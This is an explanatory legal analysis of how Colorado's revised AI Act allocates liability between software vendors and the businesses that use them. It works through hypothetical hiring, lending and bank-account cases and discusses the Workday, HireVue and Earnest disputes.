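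| Term | March draft | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Chain covers the software company | Void for damages due to the software company's own discrimination; the rest survives | Void for those damages, and possibly void altogether |
| Software company covers the chain for faults in the program | Survives, but can't cover damages for the chain's own fault | Probably the same, though void on a literal reading |
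| Cap on the software company's liability | Survives for ordinary contract claims; uncertain if it blocks repayment of the software company's share | Same |
| Chain pays for the software company's defence | Probably void if the software company is found at fault; uncertain before then | Same |

### When the customer misused the product

The ban has an exception for developers. If the chain used the program in an unintended way and the software company had met its documentation duties, the software company can still enforce the chain's promise to indemnify it.

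Suppose the company documented its program for warehouse hiring and the chain used it to choose store managers. The fault section relieves the company of liability for that use, so it should have no damages to pass on. But it may spend $80,000 on lawyers before a court accepts this, and the exception lets it recover those fees from the chain. A vendor that never sent the documents can't rely on the exception. It could still argue that the ban doesn't apply because it had no liability for discrimination.

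The March draft used the word "configured" in its rule on developers' liability but left it out of the exception's list of what makes a use intended. A vendor whose engineers had configured the program for use in choosing managers could therefore have been liable for discrimination and still able to pass the cost to its customer, if it had not otherwise intended, promoted or contracted for that use. The legislature added "configured" to the list. Deployers have no equivalent exception.

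### What the companies can still agree

The ban applies only to damages under the fault section for violations of Colorado's anti-discrimination laws. It doesn't void an indemnity for patent claims, data breaches or liability under federal civil rights law, though federal courts may object to the last of these on separate grounds. It doesn't cover penalties either, so the contract can require the software company to reimburse any penalty the attorney general obtains if the software company supplies wrong information and the chain sends defective letters as a result.

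*Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (Lieberman, 2026) advises companies to find the clauses that may fail and negotiate replacements before January 2027. The chain could ask the software company to promise that it has compared scores for men and women, to share the results, and to help with human reviews. The chain could also reserve the right to cancel and recover its fees if the program proves biased. A warranty that the program does not discriminate is also lawful, but if the chain sued under it to recover its own $180,000 share, a court might well treat the warranty as an indemnity.

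Bowen (2026), who writes for financial institutions, calls the ban a notable departure from standard vendor contracts. Bowen advises checking data-processing addenda and statements of work as well as the main agreement, because indemnities often appear in all three.

### Whether insurance will pay

Both versions let companies buy insurance for these claims and collect on it. The chain can therefore insure itself against liability for its own discrimination, although it can't have its vendor cover that liability. A vendor might try to take advantage of this by requiring the chain to add the vendor to the chain's policy. The text doesn't forbid that, but a court could decide that the arrangement has the effect of an indemnity if the chain pays the premiums.

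The chain would claim first on its employment practices policy, which covers claims by workers and job applicants. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) says that such a policy may cover discrimination by an AI hiring tool. The software company is in a weaker position because the women never applied to it for a job. It would probably claim on its errors and omissions policy, which covers faulty products and services, but its insurer might argue that discrimination belongs under employment cover. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that claims can fall into this kind of gap between policies.

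Some insurers now exclude AI claims outright. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes an "absolute" exclusion the insurer Berkley introduced for errors and omissions, directors and officers, and fiduciary liability policies. Fenwick reports that similar wording has reached employment practices policies. *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big I, gives a discrimination case over a résumé-screening tool as an example of what the broadest wording would exclude. A chain with that wording in its employment policy would have to pay its $180,000 itself.

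The best-known exclusions matter less here. In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy forms, introduced three generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August. But the ISO forms exclude bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, and a rejected job applicant usually claims something else. The forms' definition of generative AI, quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, also requires a system that can "create content or responses". A scoring program built on a language model would probably meet that definition, but an older statistical program might not.

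It is much less clear how common the exclusions are in employment and errors and omissions policies. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that she expected the exclusions to be adopted rapidly in most lines of insurance, but that some insurers might charge more instead. She knew of no leading case on how courts would read the exclusions. Policies written specifically to cover AI exist, but Fenwick says they are at an early stage and not widely adopted. Both companies should read their policies before the next renewal, particularly if they were relying on an indemnity that the Act voids.

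### The case for and against the ban

The best argument for the ban is that the rest of the fault section would achieve little without it. A large vendor could put the first sample clause in its standard terms, and a small customer would have to accept it or do without the product. The customer would then pay for faults it could not see or fix, and the vendor would have less reason to look for them. Goodwin expects both companies to keep testing their systems, partly because of the ban.

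The case against it is that companies negotiate indemnities and prices together. Suppose the software company thinks there is a 1% chance each year that it will owe $120,000 in damages and $80,000 in legal fees. Losing the chain's indemnity then costs it about $2,000 a year on average, and it may raise the $50,000 licence fee by 4% to cover this. That increase is modest, but a vendor whose program scores applicants for hundreds of employers could face many such claims at once.

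The ban also affects existing contracts, because it covers decisions made from 1 January 2027 and has no exemption for older agreements. A vendor that gave a discount in 2025 in return for an indemnity would lose the indemnity for those decisions, even though it has already given the discount. The vendor could object that Colorado's constitution forbids laws that impair contracts or apply retrospectively. The state would answer that the Act governs only future decisions.

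A more serious objection is that the ban applies regardless of which company has more bargaining power. A landlord with two employees might want a large vendor to cover all discrimination claims over its tenant-scoring program, including the landlord's own share, and the vendor might agree in order to win the sale. The vendor can spread that risk over thousands of customers, while one judgment could bankrupt the landlord. The Act voids this promise even though the stronger party didn't impose it on the weaker one. The legislature could have banned only indemnities that protect developers, but then a national retailer could have forced a small software firm to pay for the retailer's own discrimination.

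## Employment: a job applicant rejected by a purchased screening tool

Disputes over who is legally responsible for a purchased tool have advanced further in hiring than in other areas. Job applicants have brought claims against two well-known vendors, one in federal court and the other before a Colorado agency.

Suppose a 58-year-old bookkeeper in Greeley applies for an accounts job with a hotel company. The company licenses a program that ranks applicants by how closely they resemble the company's best current staff. Of the 300 applicants, 100 are over fifty. The recruiter interviews the top 30, only three of whom are over fifty. The program ranks the bookkeeper 171st, and the company rejects her on 1 March 2027.

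If the ranking had been unrelated to age, about ten of the thirty would have been over fifty, and the chance of three or fewer would have been less than 1%. The bookkeeper can't see these figures and knows only that she was qualified and didn't get an interview.

### The same rejection under three texts

| | 2024 Act | March draft | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel company, before it decides | Reasonable care against age bias, yearly impact assessment, notice | Notice | Notice |
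| Hotel company, after it rejects her | Principal reasons, correction of data, appeal | Account of the program's role, correction of data, a right to ask for human review | Much the same, but the company must provide the review if commercially reasonable |
| Vendor | Reasonable care for intended uses, documents, report of likely discrimination to the attorney general | Documents | Documents |
| If she sues for discrimination | Existing law, with no new rule on dividing fault | Existing law, and the court divides fault | The same, with an argument for wider vendor liability |

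The 2026 Act differs from the draft on human review, which matters to job applicants in particular. The Colorado AI Policy Working Group wrote that a person "may request" human review but did not expressly require the employer to provide it. The Colorado General Assembly added that the deployer, here the employer, "shall provide" it.

The draft also tied the right to correct data to the Colorado Privacy Act, which generally excludes people acting in an employment context, as Ogletree points out. An employer could therefore have argued that an applicant had no right to correct their file. The 2026 Act removes that exclusion for correction requests.

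If the hotel company had rejected the bookkeeper in October 2026, before the new duties began, the 2024 Act would probably not have helped her. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order on 27 April 2026 blocking enforcement of the Act during the litigation over it. She could still have sued under CADA.

### Which workers the Act covers

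The 2026 Act protects employees, job applicants who live in Colorado, and anyone a business evaluates for an opportunity in Colorado. A Kansas resident who applies for the Greeley job has the same rights as the bookkeeper. Under the Act's wording, a Greeley resident who applies to the hotel company for a job in Utah also has those rights.

It is less clear whether the Act covers existing employees in other states. In the March draft, the words "who are Colorado residents" followed a list of consumers, employees and job applicants, and could describe all three. In the Act, the residence condition applies only to applicants. Read literally, the Act would require the hotel company to send a letter to a desk clerk in Texas after refusing her a promotion there. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) interprets the Act as covering employees who live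 in Colorado, and a court would probably agree, since courts are reluctant to apply one state's employment rules to work done entirely in another.

The job must create, or potentially create, an employer-employee relationship. If the hotel company ranked freelance photographers for a one-off project, the Act would not apply. The contract's label won't always settle whether a worker is an employee, because the Act uses the definition in Colorado's wage law, which depends on how much control the business has over the worker.

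The Act covers promotion, pay and dismissal as well as hiring, but it excludes routine scheduling, advertising and search. If the hotel company had shown its job advertisement mainly to people under forty, the bookkeeper would have no right to a notice about it, though she might have a discrimination claim. A vendor's argument that a recruiter's query in a résumé database is only "search" looks weak if the results rank people for a particular job, because the Act lists ranking as an example of material influence.

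Hospitals and insurers escape much of the Act in their main business, but not when they hire.

### What CADA forbids employers and vendors to do

CADA determines whether the rejection itself was unlawful. *C.R.S. Section 24-34-401* defines an employer as the state, its subdivisions and "every other person employing persons within the state", except religious organisations that receive no public money. CADA sets no minimum number of employees, whereas Title VII applies only to employers with at least 15 and the federal age discrimination statute only to those with at least 20, so a small motel can face a CADA claim even if neither federal statute covers it.

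An employer may not refuse to hire an "otherwise qualified" person because of age, disability, race, sex, religion or another listed trait. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Discriminatory or unfair employment practices* gives employers an extra defence against age claims if they acted on "reasonable factors other than age". If the program favoured people with recent certificates in accounting software, the hotel company could say that the certificates explain the ranking. The defence would be weaker if the job didn't require that software.

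It is harder for the bookkeeper to show that CADA covers the vendor, because the vendor did not employ her or consider employing her. The vendor could be an employment agency, which CADA defines as anyone "undertaking to procure employees or opportunities to work for any other person" or claiming to be equipped to do so. A vendor that finds candidates and passes them to employers fits that definition, but one that only ranks people who have already applied fits it less well. The bookkeeper's case would be stronger if the vendor advertised that it would "find your next great hire".

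Even if the vendor is an agency, CADA's main rule for agencies bars them from refusing to classify a person properly or to refer her for a known vacancy. Ranking her 171st on a list the recruiter can scroll through is not obviously a refusal to refer her, though showing the recruiter only thirty names comes much closer.

The ban on aiding discrimination is more promising because it applies to any person. But the bookkeeper would have to prove that the hotel company discriminated, and the vendor would say it did not know of any bias. CADA also forbids any person to attempt a discriminatory practice "directly or indirectly", though an attempt normally implies a purpose.

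For a vendor that recruits, or that knows its rankings disfavour older people, the fault section therefore mostly confirms liability that CADA already imposes. For a vendor that only ranks applicants and knows of no bias, the March draft would have changed little, because the applicant would still have had to fit the vendor into one of these categories. Any new exposure comes from the legislature's cut to the opening subsection. That cut lets the bookkeeper argue, probably without success, that she need not fit the vendor into any category.

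### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells human resources software that many large employers use to screen applications. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with disabilities, sued Workday and not the employers, saying that the software had rejected him between 80 and 100 times, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Workday called the suit "without merit" and still denies the claims.

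The federal court in northern California dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let an amended version proceed that July. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) summarises the reasoning. The court rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. It accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because he had plausibly alleged that its customers delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. The court decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim, and nobody has yet proved them.

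In May 2025 the court conditionally certified a group action on the age claims. AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc* describes the proposed group as applicants over forty whom employers rejected through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020. Conditional certification lets the lawyers notify these applicants and invite them to join, but does not settle whether their claims belong together.

The plaintiffs then added three named applicants and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA). Workday argued that California law did not apply. At a June 2026 hearing, Judge Rita Lin called that position "odd" for a California company because it would seem to expose Workday to the laws of all fifty states, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

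Her order of 22 June kept the FEHA claims alive. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the judge relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision to hold that a vendor acting for employers is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. She also allowed a disability claim alleging that the tools rely on proxies for illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian Americans and struck a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff. The plaintiffs did not have permission to add either one.

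On 6 July Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. That ruling matters to the bookkeeper, but a judge in Colorado would not have to follow it. Nor would the judge have to follow the two federal appeals courts, in Chicago and Atlanta, that have held that only existing employees can bring such claims. As of July 2026 the case remained in the trial court, which had not decided whether the software discriminates.

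| Ground for suing a screening vendor | Federal law in *Mobley* | CADA |
|---|---|---|
| Employment agency | Rejected, because Workday did not recruit | Broad definition, but few prohibitions |
| Agent of the employer | Accepted at the pleading stage | The definition of employer does not mention agents |
| Aiding the employer's discrimination | Not the basis of the ruling | Applies to any person |

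A Colorado lawyer can't copy Mobley's theory unchanged into a CADA claim. The federal definitions of an employer expressly include agents and CADA's does not, so the claim has to rely more on the aiding provision.

Colorado's fault section would not affect *Mobley*, which rests on federal and California law and concerns rejections before 2027. But if the bookkeeper sued only the vendor under CADA, as Mobley sued only Workday, the vendor would ask the court to divide the fault and would blame the hotel company, which would not be there to defend itself. She might then collect only the vendor's share. In a group action, the jury might have to divide the fault separately for hundreds of employers, since one may have read every application while another let the program reject people without reviewing their applications.

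She might do better to avoid Colorado law. If the vendor built and runs the program in California, the June order suggests that she could sue it under FEHA even though she lives in Greeley. Sharing the cost is also harder for an employer under federal law. The US Supreme Court held in 1981 that Title VII does not let an employer make a union contribute to a back-pay award, and a hotel company seeking contribution from its software vendor would face the same obstacle.

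### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

The second dispute began in Colorado. On 19 March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Colorado affiliate, the legal group Public Justice and a private law firm filed a complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) (Public Justice, 2025). The complaint is against Intuit, a financial software company, and HireVue, which sells video interviews that software can transcribe and score.

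The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) gives the account of the complainant, D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks with a deaf accent. She had worked for Intuit each tax season since late 2019, received a bonus every year and helped lead a team of about 400 tax associates. In 2023 she warned the chair of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants. The chair promised to look into it, but D.K. heard nothing more.

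In spring 2024, with her manager's encouragement, she applied for promotion to seasonal manager. Intuit told her to take a HireVue interview. She asked for captions typed by a person, and Intuit replied that HireVue's software had subtitles she could turn on. When she began the interview, she found no such option, so she relied on her browser's automatic captions. Intuit rejected her on 13 August. A later email advised her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening".

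The complaint alleges violations of CADA, the Americans with Disabilities Act and Title VII. It argues that HireVue is liable as an employment agency, as Intuit's agent, as an indirect employer because it controlled access to jobs, and as an aider of Intuit's discrimination. It also argues that the interview was a form of job application that expressed a limitation based on disability. CADA bars both employers and employment agencies from using such forms.

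The evidence against Intuit is stronger than the evidence against HireVue. If D.K.'s account is right, she warned Intuit, and it refused the captions and had already seen its own speech software misread her accent. The case against HireVue's scoring relies on research into other speech recognition systems. One study found that several performed ten times worse for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, but the complaint alleges only that HireVue's product is "likely" to score such applicants lower. The complaint also alleges in one place that HireVue "knew or should have known" of the problem and in another that HireVue knew. The difference could matter because aiding discrimination may require actual knowledge.

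Neither agency appears to have published a decision. The fault section could not apply to D.K.'s rejection, which happened more than two years before the section would apply. The section also covers an "action", which normally means a lawsuit, so the Division would not use it to divide fault while investigating a charge.

If the same events happened in 2027 and reached a court, the section would let the jury weigh Intuit's ignored warning against HireVue's knowledge of the research. HireVue could not argue that Intuit used the product in an unintended way, because HireVue sells it for interviews. But the section covers only decisions that an automated tool materially influenced, so it would not apply if people alone had assessed the recording. Even if software scored the answers, no score influenced Intuit's refusal of captions, which was a separate wrong, and a court might not apply the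 section's division of fault to that claim. That division would not apply to the two federal claims in any case.

### Savings on assessments and the loss of evidence

Employers benefit from the end of the 2024 Act's risk programs and yearly assessments. Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* describes the result as substantially reducing their compliance burden.

But a yearly assessment comparing older and younger applicants would also have shown the hotel company that three of the thirty people it interviewed were over fifty. Without one, the company may first learn this from a report by the bookkeeper's expert witness.

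The records matter because of how courts decide disparate-impact cases. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* sets out the federal steps for such claims:

1. The applicant identifies a specific practice, neutral on its face, that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less effect on the group, and which the employer refused to adopt.

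The second step is difficult for the hotel company because it has to show that resembling its current staff predicts good bookkeeping, and the vendor probably has any study of that question. The 2026 Act requires the vendor to disclose known limitations, but not to prove that the program works. For federal age claims, the employer can instead rely on a reasonable factor other than age, but it still needs evidence of what the program measured.

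An audit can also hurt the employer. If the hotel company finds the gap and keeps using the tool anyway, the bookkeeper's lawyer will use the audit to argue that the company discriminated knowingly. If the audit recommended a fairer setting and the company declined it, the third step becomes easier for her. Companies sometimes try to avoid this by having lawyers commission the audit and keeping it confidential, but then they can't easily use it to show a jury that they took care.

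California's civil rights rules address the problem more directly by letting employers accused of AI-related discrimination use their audits in defence. Some lawyers call this a "backdoor mandate" to audit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates*. A Connecticut bill takes a similar approach. Colorado's Act has no such provision, so an employer must rely on ordinary discrimination law for its audit to carry any weight. Ogletree still advises employers to keep auditing, which is good advice for a company willing to act on what it finds.

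### Human review when the job has gone

Ogletree quotes an example from the attorney general's August draft rules of what an employer should tell an unsuccessful candidate. In the example, the employer explains that an automated system scored the candidate and that this score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. The hotel company can't say this, because nobody interviewed the bookkeeper. It would have to tell her that the program's ranking determined who got an interview, and her lawyer could use that statement to show that the program materially influenced the decision.

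By the time she asks for human review, the job may already be filled. If the company rejects her on 1 March, it has until 31 March to send the letter. If she then asks for review on 2 April, the company could take until 17 May to finish it under the August timetable. The draft required employers to suspend an adverse outcome "where possible", but few would leave a post empty for eleven weeks in case a rejected applicant asked for review.

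An employer might argue that reviewing a rejection after the vacancy is filled is not commercially reasonable because it can't change the result. That is sometimes true of a single post, but it is less convincing for a hotel company that hires bookkeepers every few months and could consider the applicant for the next opening. The staff time needed is also a weak excuse on its own. If one in ten of the 270 people who got no interview asked for review, and each review took twenty minutes, the company would spend nine hours on them.

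Ogletree thinks that decisions affecting a person's livelihood, particularly terminations, could trigger the August draft's presumption in favour of review, which applies when someone loses a basic human need. A rejected applicant has a weaker claim to that presumption than a dismissed employee, because the applicant never had the job.

Human review also affects who is at fault. If a trained employee with the power to overrule the program reads the bookkeeper's file and confirms the rejection, the vendor will say that the employer made the decision. If the reviewer reverses it, the employer has a record suggesting that the program's rejection was wrong. Careful review is worth doing because it may prevent a lawsuit, but a reviewer who approves every ranking gives the vendor a defence without helping the applicant.

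### Does a reputable vendor protect the employer?

Buying a screening tool from an established company reduces an employer's legal risk in some ways. An employer that chose a respected product, read its documents and followed them is unlikely to have intended any discrimination, which reduces the risk of compensatory and punitive damages. The employer can also argue that it should bear a smaller share of the fault.

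But CADA has no defence for employers that trusted their vendor. The hotel company decided whom to interview, and if the bias was unintended, the vendor's reputation does not reduce the back pay the company owes.

A vendor's reputation is also poor evidence of how its program will perform in a particular use. Workday and HireVue are established vendors, and the allegations against them concern their ordinary products. A program might rank warehouse staff fairly but bookkeepers unfairly, because the hotel company's "best current staff" in accounts all happen to be under forty. The vendor could then argue that its method was sound and that the bias came from the customer.

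Reliance on a vendor becomes much harder to defend after a warning. D.K. says she told Intuit about the problem a year before it sent her to the same interview. An employer in that position needs to show how it responded, and the vendor's reputation or a general assurance that the product is fair won't be enough.

### How each side judges the change

Lawyers for employers mostly welcomed the new approach, under which employers avoid the assessments but still have to understand the tools they buy. The law firm blog Law and the Workplace called the March draft a positive development for employers, and Ogletree expects the 2026 Act to give them materially greater clarity. The lawyers became less enthusiastic when the draft rules appeared. Seyfarth warned in August that employers might need explanations of individual decisions and a record of where the data came from, which their vendors do not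 currently supply.

Worker advocates were more guarded. The People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a coalition of progressive and labour groups, said it was "cautiously optimistic" about the bill and would watch the disclosures to workers, according to Kiowa County Press' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law*. D.K. criticizes the tools themselves, writing in an account published by the ACLU of Oklahoma that "these systems were not built for people like me." A notice before the interview would not have made the questions accessible to her.

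The argument for disclosure is that it lets applicants discover a pattern none of them could see alone. Bloomberg Government quotes one observer who expects enough information to accumulate for "a reckoning". That could happen, because each letter gives the applicant a way to learn the vendor's name, and lawyers can then look for other people the same program ranked low.

But it depends on somebody bringing the cases. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before a 2025 executive order turned federal agencies away from disparate-impact enforcement, the EEOC had filed no suit of its own over an employer's use of AI, though it had filed a brief supporting Mobley. A private lawyer would look at how much the bookkeeper could win. If the job paid $52,000 a year and she found equivalent work after five months, her back pay would be about $22,000. If she won, the court could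 make the hotel company pay her legal fees, but her lawyer might have to spend far more than $22,000 on experts before finding out whether the program was biased.

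## Lending and banking: a refused loan and a closed account

Unlike most rejected job applicants, rejected borrowers have had a legal right to an explanation since the 1970s. Colorado's proposed notices would therefore add to letters that lenders already send. Checking accounts are different, because federal law doesn't generally require a bank to explain why it closed one.

Suppose a bus driver in Fort Collins applies online for an $18,000 car loan. The lender buys a score from a software company, which calculates it from her credit report, her recent bank transactions and the default rate among past borrowers in her ZIP code. The lender refuses anyone who scores below 600. She scores 570, so the lender refuses her on 8 February 2027.

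### The notices federal law already requires

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, the lender must tell the driver its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If it refuses the loan, it must either give her the principal reasons in writing or notify her in writing that she can ask for them within 60 days. Under Regulation B, the lender can't cite "internal standards" or failure to reach a qualifying score as a reason, so telling her that she scored 570 isn't enough. It has to find out what lowered the score, and the vendor may be the only one who knows.

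The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also applies because the lender used her credit report. The lender must name the credit bureau that supplied the report and tell her she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. If it used a credit score, it must give her the score, the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered hers.

These letters may not name the company that made the program. If that company collects data on people and sells reports about them to lenders, it may count as a credit reporting company, and the lender would then have to name it. If it only runs its program on data the lender supplies, it probably doesn't count, and the driver would learn the credit bureau's name but not the software company's.

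### What the combined notice must add

The Colorado AI Policy Working Group's March draft lets a lender meet Colorado's requirements in the same letter as its ECOA notice. The letter must include anything Colorado requires that the federal notice lacks, and the lender must send it within 30 days after the decision, Colorado's deadline. The draft suggests a brief statement that an automated tool materially influenced the decision, with instructions for getting more information and using the rights to correction and review.

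| What the driver can find out or ask for | Federal notices | Colorado's addition |
|---|---|---|
| The decision and the main reasons | Yes, though the lender may wait for her to request the reasons | None |
| The credit bureau's name and any credit score used | Yes | None |
| The program's role in the decision | No | Yes |
| The program's name, version and developer | No | On request, if the vendor has supplied them |
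| Correction of errors | Through the credit bureau | Through the lender, though banks may dispute this |
| Review by a person | No | If commercially reasonable |

The Colorado General Assembly rewrote the rule in the 2026 Act. A lender now complies if its federal notice "also satisfies" Colorado's requirements, which is nearly circular. The legislature dropped the phrase "combined notice" but kept the passage allowing the brief statement, so a lender can still send one letter. The new wording gives lenders less guidance on what to add, but it makes clear that a standard federal letter is not enough.

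The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules accepted a federal notice that also explained the driver's Colorado rights and how to request details of the program, without requiring a description of the program's role. The Act requires that description and makes no exception for lenders. The description takes only one sentence, so a lender should include it whatever the rules allow.

Colorado requires notice before the program influences the decision, so the lender still needs a notice on its application page even if it sends a letter afterward. Counteroffers are a less obvious problem. If the lender offers the driver $9,000 instead of $18,000 and she does not accept, Regulation B gives it up to 90 days after the offer to send the notice of refusal. Under the Colorado Act, the smaller offer may be an adverse outcome, in which case the lender has only 30 days. A lender that programs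 its system for the federal deadline could miss the state one.

Higher interest rates create another mismatch between federal and Colorado notice rules. A lender that approves the driver at 15% instead of 9% may owe her only a "risk-based pricing" notice under the FCRA. The Act's rule on credit notices covers lenders that must send an ECOA notice, so it doesn't clearly cover this lender. The August draft extended the rule to pricing notices. A higher rate triggers the Colorado duty only if it is reasonably likely to materially limit, delay or effectively deny her access to the loan.

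### Whether a bank must correct its own data

Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, writes that the Act requires banks to show customers all the data AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and to let them correct mistakes. This fairly describes what the attorney general's office intends, but a bank has an argument against the correction duty.

The Act ties the right to correct data to the Colorado Privacy Act, which exempts financial institutions covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main privacy law for banks. For this right, the legislature overrode several of the Privacy Act's exemptions, including those for employment records and for data held by public utilities, but not the one for financial institutions. A bank could infer that the legislature meant to keep that exemption.

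The state would answer that the 2026 Act imposes its own duty on every deployer and names financial services as a covered field. It could add that the Act's separate clause on Gramm-Leach-Bliley excuses only disclosures that would violate that law, and that showing a customer her own data normally wouldn't violate it. The state's reading fits the Act's purpose better, but the bank's argument has enough support in the text that a court might accept it. Whichever reading a court adopts, the driver can use the federal process to dispute errors in a credit report.

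A compliance program designed for California may not be enough for lenders in Colorado. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, noted in August that Colorado's Act covers data sets that California's automated-decision rules exempt. California's privacy law excludes much of the personal data that banks hold under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.

### Colorado's discrimination laws and credit

The fault section divides responsibility only in suits under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, so the driver needs one of those laws to cover her loan. Suppose she is Latina, and the ZIP code factor lowers Latino applicants' scores without better predicting whether they will repay.

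CADA's housing rules would cover a mortgage, but for a car loan the applicant would probably have to rely on its public accommodations rules. An online lender might object that it isn't a "place" of public accommodation. That argument looks weak, since Colorado argued that the same rules bound a website designer, and when the US Supreme Court ruled for the designer in 2023, it did so on free-speech grounds.

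The public accommodations rules do not list age, so an older borrower refused a car loan would have to rely on another law. Colorado's Uniform Consumer Credit Code forbids lenders to refuse consumer credit, or offer it on worse terms, because of age, race, sex and certain other traits. The fault section covers suits under "state anti-discrimination laws, including" CADA, but does not define the phrase. The credit code's ban on discrimination should qualify even though it is part of a statute on credit, but a vendor that wants to avoid sharing fault could dispute that.

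The vendor is easier to hold liable under the public accommodations rules than under CADA's employment rules. The public accommodations rules forbid any "person" to deny someone equal service "directly or indirectly", and are not limited to the business that deals with the customer. The driver could argue that a company whose score led to the refusal denied her credit indirectly. The credit code is less useful to her against a vendor because it mainly binds lenders.

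Her claim would be harder to win if the bias was unintended. CADA expressly recognises disparate-impact claims in employment, but it is less clear that its public accommodations rules do. The lender would argue that refusing someone "because of" ancestry requires intent, and that neither it nor the vendor considered ancestry.

Her loss would be modest. If she borrows elsewhere at 15% instead of 9%, she pays about $3,300 more in interest over five years. If each company owes only its own share and the court divides the fault 60/40, the lender owes $1,980 and the vendor $1,320. Neither company would pay a lawyer to argue over these amounts. But a vendor whose score similarly affected 2,000 borrowers would face about $2.6 million in liability, and might face similar claims over loans made by its other customers.

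### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies long treated ECOA as covering lending practices with unjustified unequal effects, known as disparate impact, but the US Supreme Court has never decided whether it does. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. That November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed to remove it from Regulation B, its rule implementing ECOA.

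A borrower can still argue in court that ECOA covers unequal effects, since a 2024 Supreme Court decision requires judges to interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. But she can't expect much help from federal regulators. Disparate-impact claims over home loans have stronger legal support, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them, and an agency can't overrule that decision by changing its own rules.

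The federal changes do not amend CADA or Colorado's credit code, but they make it more likely that a borrower's claim over unintended bias will depend on state law, where the fault section can apply. If the driver can prove intentional discrimination, she can also sue under ECOA, which provides its own damages and does not use Colorado's rule on dividing fault. A fintech company that regularly helps set a bank's loan terms may count as a creditor under ECOA, but a vendor that only supplies a score probably doesn't.

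### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its automated underwriting. Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell alleged that Earnest's models for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at each applicant's college, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest's system had also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Campbell alleged too that Earnest had failed to test its models for unequal effects and had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for their rejection.

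The settlement also required Earnest to adopt written policies for its models, test them for unfair results and report to the attorney general. No court ruled on the allegations. Like the ZIP code rate in the driver's score, the college default rate makes an applicant's assessment depend partly on how other people repaid their loans.

Earnest was both the lender and the developer of the models, so it had no vendor to share the cost of the settlement. A lender that had bought the same models might have paid just as much at first, because the attorney general would most likely have pursued the company that refused the loans, and a settlement does not require a court to divide fault. The lender would then have had to recover money from its vendor under their contract.

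Colorado's proposed ban on indemnities covers damages for discrimination but not civil penalties, so whether a vendor may cover a lender's payment could depend on how the payment is labeled. A lender that expects its vendor to contribute should find out what the payment is for before it signs.

### A checking account closed on an automated flag

Suppose a waiter in Grand Junction deposits his cash tips three or four times a week. His bank uses a vendor's monitoring program, which gives his account a risk score of 92 out of 100. The bank closes the account on 15 March 2027, and he finds out when his card stops working.

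ECOA does not help him because a checking account isn't credit. The FCRA would require a notice if the bank had relied on a report from a company that tracks people's past bank accounts, but this bank used only its own records. A Colorado notice might be the only explanation he could get. The Department of Law's August draft includes the sample wording "Bank ABC closed your checking account." Whether the bank owes him the notice depends on why the program flagged him.

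The March draft has one exclusion for fraud prevention, which includes identity checks, controls against money laundering and terrorist financing, and compliance with economic sanctions. The legislature split it into three. The 2026 Act separately excludes activities relating to technologies used for:

- money-laundering and terrorist-financing controls, along with cybersecurity
- economic sanctions compliance
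- fraud prevention, including identity verification and the monitoring that state or federal law requires

If the program flagged the waiter because frequent cash deposits can be a sign of money laundering, the Act probably excludes the closure. Under the Act, the bank would then owe him no notice, and he would have no right to correction or human review. If the program instead predicted that he would overdraw his account or never earn the bank a profit, the Act probably covers the closure.

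| What the score of 92 measures | Does the Act cover the closure? |
|---|---|
| Similarity to known money laundering | Probably not |
| Likelihood that someone has stolen his identity | Probably not |
| Likelihood that he will overdraw the account | Probably yes |
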